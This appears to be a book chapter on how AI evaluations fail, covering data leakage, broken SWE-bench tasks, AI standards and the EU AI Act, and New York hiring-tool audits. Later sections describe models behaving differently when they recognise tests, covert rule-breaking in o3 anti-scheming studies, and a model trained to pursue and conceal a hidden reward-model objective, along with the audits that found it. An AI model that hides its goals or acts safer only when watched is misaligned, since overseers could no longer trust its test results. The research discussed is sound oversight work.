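A model that predicts sepsis from an order for antibiotics has, in effect, been given part of the answer. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how the data was collected or prepared, and that won't exist when the model is used. One of the paper's examples is a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. The neural lender would have the same problem if its records included the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower.

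Leakage can also happen without any suspicious feature. If a data set contains duplicates, the same case may end up in both the training and test data. Some studies of tissue images trained models on one picture of a patient and tested them on another of the same patient, although their claims were about new patients. A model that predicts the future gets an unfair advantage if its training data come from later years than its test data.

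Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found errors in 294 papers. Every review found leakage. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found something wrong. The share of papers with problems also varies widely between reviews. A review of legal prediction found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one of software engineering found them in 11 of 58.

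Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine learning predicts the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves reviewed 12 papers on the subject. Four compared the two approaches, and the claims in all four depended on leakage.

In one of them, by Muchlinski and others, the error was in how the researchers filled gaps in the data. Many countries lack figures for some years, so researchers estimate the missing values from the rows they have, a step called imputation. Muchlinski and his co-authors did this for the training and test data together, which can leak the answer. Suppose a country's income is missing for a year in which war broke out, and the software uses the "war" column to find similar rows. It will fill in an income typical of countries at war. A flexible model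 can learn to spot such values and seem to predict the war, even though the income figure was calculated using the record of that war.

Two more papers incorrectly reused a data set whose missing values had been filled in, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) reports that, in at least one comparison, the corrected models also did no better than predicting war this year if there was war last year.

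In this case, rerunning the original code on the original data would not have exposed the leak, because it would have given the published numbers again. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore count a result as reproducible only if the code and data are available *and* the analysis is correct. They also report that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers without going through the code.

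The standard defence is to hold back test data that the developers never touch. Organisers of prediction contests do this by keeping the answers to themselves, but a scientist usually has the whole data set from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore wrote a 21-question form in which researchers must argue that each kind of leakage is absent. They say it would have exposed the leak in all four papers, but a reader still needs the code and data to check the answers, and a company with a proprietary model rarely provides them. Holding back data also doesn't help with an input like the reminder letters, which would be in both the training and the test data. To catch that problem, someone has to know when each fact about a loan becomes available.

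### Tests that measure something else

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a published test may well be in the training data. A high score then partly measures memorization. Even if a model has never seen the test, a test called "reasoning" may measure something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

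In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues break construct validity down into questions that a buyer could ask. Does the test look like a sensible measure of the quality it is meant to measure? Do its tasks cover all the important parts of that quality? Do its results agree with those of tests for similar qualities, and only with those? Only 16% of the benchmarks came with any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty.

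The question about agreement has a mathematical form. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, which in its simplest version treats a model's score on benchmark $i$ as

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If $\theta$ and every $x_i$ are on a standard scale and the peculiarities are unrelated, two benchmarks have a correlation of $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Two good mathematics tests with $\lambda$ values of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.2, at least one of them mostly measures something else. Even a correlation of 0.72 may only reflect bigger models doing better at everything, if both tests correlate just as strongly with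 a vocabulary test.

Statistics of this kind can't show that a test marks right answers wrong, so someone has to read the questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. Three engineers checked every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the cases, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%,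 the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were unsolvable and the rest sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show progress.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three reproduced some of the original repairs or problem texts. The questioning model had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

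OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human judgment found that 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) were broken, and a separate team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

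If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests so lenient that they accept an incomplete repair. In other cases, the model may have guessed the unstated requirement or known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

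Benchmark audits like these are useful, but they come late, and what they find depends on where the auditors look. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so it could find tests that reject good work but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad work. A company whose models are scored on the benchmark also has more reason to look for tests that reject good work. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and people grade. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

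### Systems that recognise a test

Even a well-made test can mislead if the system can tell that it is one. The confidence bounds for error-free tests assume that test cases are a random sample of future cases. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers at a rate of $a$ when it recognises a test and at a rate of $b$ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test cases, the tests will show a rate of

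$$r a + (1-r)\,b.$$

With $a = 0$, $b = 1\%$ and $r = 90\%$, the measured rate in tests is 0.1%. In real use, where the chatbot has no test to recognise, the rate is 1%, ten times as high. Running more tests would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

Language models can often tell whether they are being tested or are in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The human score suggests that many tests look artificial. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. That figure excludes tests the model recognised but didn't mention.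 Newer models may well be better at recognising tests than these two.

Recognising a test makes a model's result less reliable only if the model behaves differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, found such a change. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, and nobody can tell how much from the 0.4% alone.

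Calculating the rate only from cases in which the model didn't mention a test helps a little, but those cases aren't a random sample. The most dramatic scenarios, such as a chance to sabotage an employer, are probably the easiest to recognise as tests and so the most likely to be excluded, yet they are the ones evaluators most want to know about.

Evaluators try to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use. Privacy limits how many records they can use, and some situations can only be simulated because testing them for real would be too dangerous, such as giving an untested system control of a power station. A test that looks realistic to people may also differ from real use in ways a model can detect.

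Monitoring a system after release avoids the problem of artificial tests, since the cases are real, and it can also detect changes in the population. Some regulators now require it. However, it finds a failure only after someone has been affected, and only if the failure shows up in the data. The lender will notice if borrowers its network approved stop repaying, but not if the network refuses someone who would have repaid. To measure how often this happens, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants its network refuses and accept the losses.

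## What do technical standards ask of AI developers?

A technical standard is a document in which a committee sets out requirements or guidance for a product, a test or an organisation. Companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. A standard can lead customers to expect a precaution and give auditors something to check. For example, approving a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse costs a lender money, and customers can't see whether the lender does this unless someone checks.

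A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops many of the international standards for AI. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Some of these standards cover how a company is run and others cover how to test a model, so a vendor's claim to "meet ISO standards" means little until the vendor says which one.

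### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, the policies, roles and routine checks that organisations use to run their AI work. The first edition, ISO (2023), is still current. To get a certificate, a company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 measures, called controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. One control requires the company to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify the criteria.

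Suppose the lender requires the network to predict repayment correctly for at least 80% of 1,000 past borrowers. The network gets 88% right and the lender files the result, which satisfies the control. But if 90% of those borrowers repaid, a network that predicted that everybody would repay would have scored 90%, so the lender's network may be useless. A good auditor would ask why the lender chose 80%, but the standard doesn't supply a better number.

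A lot therefore depends on the auditors, and someone who has spent years auditing factories might not notice that 88% is a bad score. ISO leaves certification to separate bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, also in its first edition, was published in July 2025 and sets requirements for these bodies in addition to the general rules for auditing management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, points out that this market is new and that the certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria.

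### Instructions for testing and explaining

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including the proofs that verifiers produce. It describes properties such as stability (the output stays the same when the input changes) and sensitivity (how much the output varies). Developers have to state the domain, which is the set of inputs for which they claim the property.

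For example, the lender might claim that its decision never changes if an applicant's income is off by up to 100. No rule with an income threshold can satisfy this claim for every applicant. The lending tree refuses an applicant with no default, savings of 5,000 and an income of 29,950, but approves the same applicant at 30,000. The lender can prove the claim only for a domain that leaves out incomes within 100 of the threshold. The standard requires the lender to state that domain, so a reader can see which applicants the proof doesn't cover. The standard doesn't determine whether 100 is the right margin.

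ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explanations. ISO (2025) published the first edition in September 2025 as a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. The document describes methods that can help different groups reach their "explainability objectives". The lender would start from what B needs, which is to know what to change. A contrastive reason with the figure of 20,000 therefore suits B better than a list of Shapley values, which might be more useful to a developer. But the document offers descriptions and guidance, so a lender that gives B a misleading feature attribution hasn't broken any rule in it.

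### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 grades how much an autonomous system reveals. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published it in 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021. It has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. If B applies through the lender's app, the scale for users would look roughly like this:

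| Level | What users get | What B might see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation | The refusal |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example scenarios | A leaflet on how the lender decides |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice application |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system just did | "Past default and savings below 20,000" |
| 4 | On request, what the system would do in a given situation | "Approval with savings of 20,000" |
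| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Answers that take account of what B already knows |

Level 4 gives B the information that a feature attribution couldn't. A buyer can also compare two products by their levels, which they can't do with 42001 certificates.

The standard defines transparency as passing on information that is honest and relevant to the causes of a decision, so a misleading explanation should not count. But Alan Winfield, who led the drafting, and his colleagues wrote in a 2021 article that an assessor only has to determine whether the property required at each level is demonstrably present. An assessor can easily confirm that an app has a "why?" button, but someone has to test its answers against the model to find out whether they are true. The standard also lets designers decide which level their system needs.

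### Frameworks and codes

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary and does not lead to certification. It organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", developers should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Such a document would have been useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the first Epic sepsis model. The framework sets no limit on acceptable drops in performance because it is meant for every kind of organisation.

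NIST is trying to fill in some of the detail with its drafts on testing and evaluation. It calls the earliest ones "zero drafts" because it collects public comments on them and then passes the text to standards committees as a starting point. This should save the committees time, and it lets people who can't afford to sit on one take part.

Professional codes require even less. Ridley complained that the Association for Computing Machinery's principles only "encourage" explanations, and the association kept that verb when it revised them in 2022. A lender can therefore say it supports the principles while giving B no reason at all. Supporters of voluntary codes argue that legislation is too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Ridley takes this argument seriously but notes that voluntary schemes had a poor record in protecting privacy.

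### How a standard gets legal force

In the European Union, following a standard can have a legal effect. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

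1. The Commission requests standards for particular articles of the law from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend and advise, but they have no vote and don't write the text.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law. Among other things, its tests should be reproducible and its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
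4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the legal requirements it covers to be met.

A company may prove compliance in some other way, but then it has to make the whole case itself.

The first standard to complete this procedure for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. The presumption covers only Article 17, on quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". A lender that follows the standard gets no presumption that its network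 is accurate or that its staff can oversee it properly. In July the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data sets were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité.

A 42001 certificate doesn't fill the gap. The European Commission considered that standard for Article 17 but rejected it because its definition of risk and its overall objective differ from the AI Act's. ISO's management standards treat risk as roughly whatever might affect an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses a small profit, but the applicant might lose a home. 42001 has since become a European standard, and CEN's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. European standard status doesn't by itself confer a presumption of conformity, so a company can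 truthfully advertise that it meets "EN ISO/IEC 42001" and still not have one.

### The law waits for the standards

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023. According to slides published by the Council of the European Union, the original deadline was April 2025 and the next was August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Even if the committee had met the second deadline, companies would have had no time to put the standards into practice.

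CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency measure that lets the organisations publish a draft without a final vote if it does well in public consultation. They can then address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but the published version may contain faults that commenters have already reported.

It didn't save enough time. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of "the delayed preparation of standards", according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). For systems that assess creditworthiness, such as the lender's, the new date is 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

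Lawmakers finished the AI Act in 2024, but the committee needed until late 2026 to get one standard through the whole procedure, which undercuts the common argument that committees can move faster than parliaments. Comparability is a better argument for standards. In the Boston study, the same sepsis model looked good or poor depending on how the researchers scored it. A standard requiring every vendor to score each prediction separately would prevent a lot of confusion, even if experts could argue for other methods. Shared vocabulary is useful for the same reason, although the two meanings of "risk" show how hard it is to achieve.

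### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The European Commission answered that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts were from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent. It also thinks industry should have a central role, because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

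The questionnaire is inconclusive. "Independents" could include consultants with clients in the industry, and the group asks in its complaint that consultants disclose their clients. Outsiders can't check the figures either, because the committee's internal platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission says it has no official statistics on this. The number of experts also doesn't measure their influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years.

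An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management standards, and a trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. This is some evidence that big companies don't control everything. The EU pays such organisations to take part. The trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year for all their standards work, not only AI. But the organisations still say that the long procedures and the cost make it hard to participate. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

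Access to the finished text is also a problem. ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for 42001, so B would have to pay to find out what the lender's certificate means. In 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once its reference is in the Official Journal, but not the drafts or minutes, which might show how the committee reached its decisions.

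Some of those decisions aren't technical. One of JTC 21's unfinished standards deals with measuring and managing bias. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants from one district would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 from another. A lender that could predict this perfectly would approve exactly those applicants. To approve the same number from each district, say 65, it would have to refuse 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who wouldn't. Whether fairness means equal approval rates or equal accuracy is a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer. The committee can choose one measure for everybody or leave the choice to each lender, which could then pick the measure that makes it look best.

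The Commission can reject a standard that doesn't match the law, and EU governments and the European Parliament can object to one after publication. These safeguards work best when the law is specific. The AI Act doesn't define a fair approval rate, so a committee could choose either measure without clearly contradicting the law.

### Do certified companies have better AI?

No published study seems to compare the AI failures of companies with and without a 42001 certificate. The standard dates only from December 2023, and a fair comparison would be difficult. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, and companies that monitor their systems well will probably record more failures than companies that don't.

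The nearest evidence comes from ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that had adopted the standard with similar ones that hadn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A management standard may well benefit a company, but the study gives little reason to expect a large gain in safety, and it did not concern AI. A hospital or bank that is shown a 42001 certificate should still ask for the test results.

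## What can an audit of an AI system establish?

A vendor's test results are more convincing when somebody with no stake in them has checked them. An auditor does this by comparing a system, or the organisation that runs it, against a stated criterion. Without a criterion, even an honest expert with full access cannot determine whether a hiring tool is fair. The auditor also needs access to the relevant facts, the competence to interpret them, and independence from the people who want a good result.

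New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law took effect in July 2023.

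### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who go on to the next stage, and its impact ratio is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

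The tool looks bad by this standard, but the sample is small. The standard error is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{42}-\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{60}-\frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.143.$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.93. The true ratio could be above or below 0.8, and a sample of 200 applicants is too small to tell which. If the sample had included 500 men and 500 women, with each group's selection rate unchanged, the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.79, and the auditor could say with reasonable confidence that the ratio was below 0.8.

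The city's rules require a ratio for every combination of sex and race or ethnicity, where the numbers are smallest, but they don't require an interval. In one of the rules' examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. These women make up less than 2% of the data, and an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that small, but must give a reason and report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids false alarms, but a tool could treat a small group badly for years without any auditor calculating that group's ratio.

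Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the audit would not show that the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

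### Does the law set a pass mark?

Neither the law nor the city's rules set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An audit under this law therefore establishes what the ratios were in some set of data, and readers must judge whether they are acceptable.

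Other laws may still apply. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise disparate impact expressly as a form of employment discrimination. An applicant's lawyer could presumably use a low published ratio as evidence, but the employer could answer that the tool is job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. At the federal level, by contrast, an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority.

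This combination gives employers an incentive not to commission an audit, because publishing a bad result may help someone sue them.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every audit under the law that they could find. They had to search employers' websites one by one because the city keeps no public collection of audits. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

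In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier collection of 13 reports contained 386 ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. The two results are consistent because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and these are spread randomly across audits, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one. A single low ratio among many small groups is therefore weak evidence of bias.

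Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose another 50 people applied to the tool above without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 42/150, or 28%. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 92/150, or 61%. With the men's rate still at 60%, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.47 to 1.02.

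Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. That assumption is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

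Some audits reveal almost nothing about the hiring tool. An employer without enough records for a statistically significant audit may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

Records of real use have a different weakness, which is that auditors may pool them from several employers. Three quarters of the reports used such records, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. If most employers use a tool leniently and one sets a strict cut-off, the pooled ratio could look acceptable even though the strict employer rejects nearly everybody from one group.

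In 54% of the audits, at least one reported impact ratio exceeded 1, which should be impossible because the definition divides by the highest rate. These errors arose mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to count when looking for the highest rate. One auditor also declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

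### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The study could not show that any particular employer had broken the law, although the low numbers look like widespread noncompliance.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two companies can therefore run identical software and have different duties, depending on how each says it makes decisions. An employer that publishes no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have done an audit and withheld a bad result. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for this situation,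 because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The published audits are therefore a poor sample of the tools in use. Employers with good results have more reason to publish, so the ratios across all tools in use could well be worse than the published ones.

The fines probably don't change the calculation much. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of use counts separately, so a single tool could in theory cost its user $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost a large employer much more, and the employer is fined only if the city finds the violation.

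New York City has rarely found a violation of its AI hiring law. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had examined what 32 companies published and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency responsible. Because enforcement depended on complaints, the calls that never got through could alone have kept the number of identified cases low.

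The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and, where appropriate, having employers demonstrate their tools. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions a policy statement on AI enforcement by three city agencies. The law was still in effect in November 2026, when Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) listed the city among the places that protect workers this way. But better complaint handling won't help with the employers that have declared their tools exempt, because applicants can't know how much weight an employer gave a score.

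Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). It also bars them from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. An auditor working for an Illinois employer therefore has a firmer criterion than one in New York, although someone still has to decide how large an effect counts as discrimination.

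### How much can an auditor see?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the New York rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can see the software's inner workings or the training data. Auditors can calculate selection rates from a table of past outcomes, but the table doesn't show why the rates differ, which an employer would need to know to fix the tool.

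Auditors of AI systems can have very different degrees of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs, count errors, compare groups | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tries |
| Model internals and training data | Inspect the weights, search the data, change the network's activity and watch the effect | How the company uses the model, and test results it never published |
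| Company records and staff | Compare public claims with internal tests, question employees, examine how decisions were made | Anything that the company kept out of its records and its employees don't mention |

Queries require the fewest resources and work well for testing claims about typical behaviour, but they are poor at detecting rare or deliberately hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular code out of a million equally likely ones, 10,000 random queries have about a 1% chance of including it. An auditor with access to the training data might find the code by searching that data.

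More access doesn't guarantee a more reliable conclusion. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes access from verification, the ability to check a claim about a system. Even with a model's complete weights, an auditor might have no way to confirm that customers are using the same model. One possible solution is a published code like the one that ties a lender to its secret rule. The paper lists verifiable audits among the field's open problems.

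Broad access is also a security risk, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies can reduce the risk by letting auditors work on the premises. They can also reduce it by running the auditors' tests themselves, but then the auditors have to trust the company to run them properly.

### Finding a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how much an auditor's access to a model matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

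The objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then trained it to exploit many of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit preferences it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

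The teams had three days and didn't know what the objective was.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Model weights and training data | All three found the objective |
| One | Queries only, without the training data | Did not find it |

The successful teams searched the training data, used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant signals inside the network, and tried prompts designed to get around the model's training to conceal its objective. One such prompt had the model write both sides of a conversation with a user. That training covered only the model's own replies, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective.

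This is encouraging evidence for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. If the data made the difference, a company that lets auditors inspect the weights but withholds the training data may be giving them less useful access than it appears to. The teams also knew there was something to find. A real auditor who finds nothing has to decide whether the model has no problem or the search missed it, and the experiment doesn't measure how often auditors would get that wrong.

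Companies have since tried to automate this work. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI system working alone identified the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many separate investigations. AI auditors can repeat an investigation far more often than people can, which partly makes up for the low success rate of each attempt.

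A newer test set, *AuditBench* (2026), contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models don't admit to when asked. *AuditBench* reports that some investigation tools that worked well on their own did not help an AI auditor that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. The developer of a new tool therefore has to show that it helps auditors find more problems.

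All of these models had faults that researchers had planted. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be vaguer or spread over more of the data, and nobody has a list of them to check an audit's findings against.

### Auditing the most advanced developers

An auditor can't rely on one ratio to assess a general-purpose model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits of the leading developers should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to a chatbot. They define "frontier" systems as those no more than about a year behind the best ones.

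They want auditors to examine the company as a whole as well as its models, because an evaluation of the finished product would miss harm that a model can cause before customers see it. For example, thieves could copy the model, or employees could give it too much control over the company's own computers.

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best that current practice offers, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors need more non-public information, take less of what the company says on trust and cover risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.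 At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

The scale's main benefit is that it shows the limits of an audit. Today, a developer that says it "passed an independent audit" could mean that outsiders spent a week sending questions to a model. If the audit report has to state a level, readers know that a level 1 audit would probably not detect a company's deliberate attempt to mislead its auditors.

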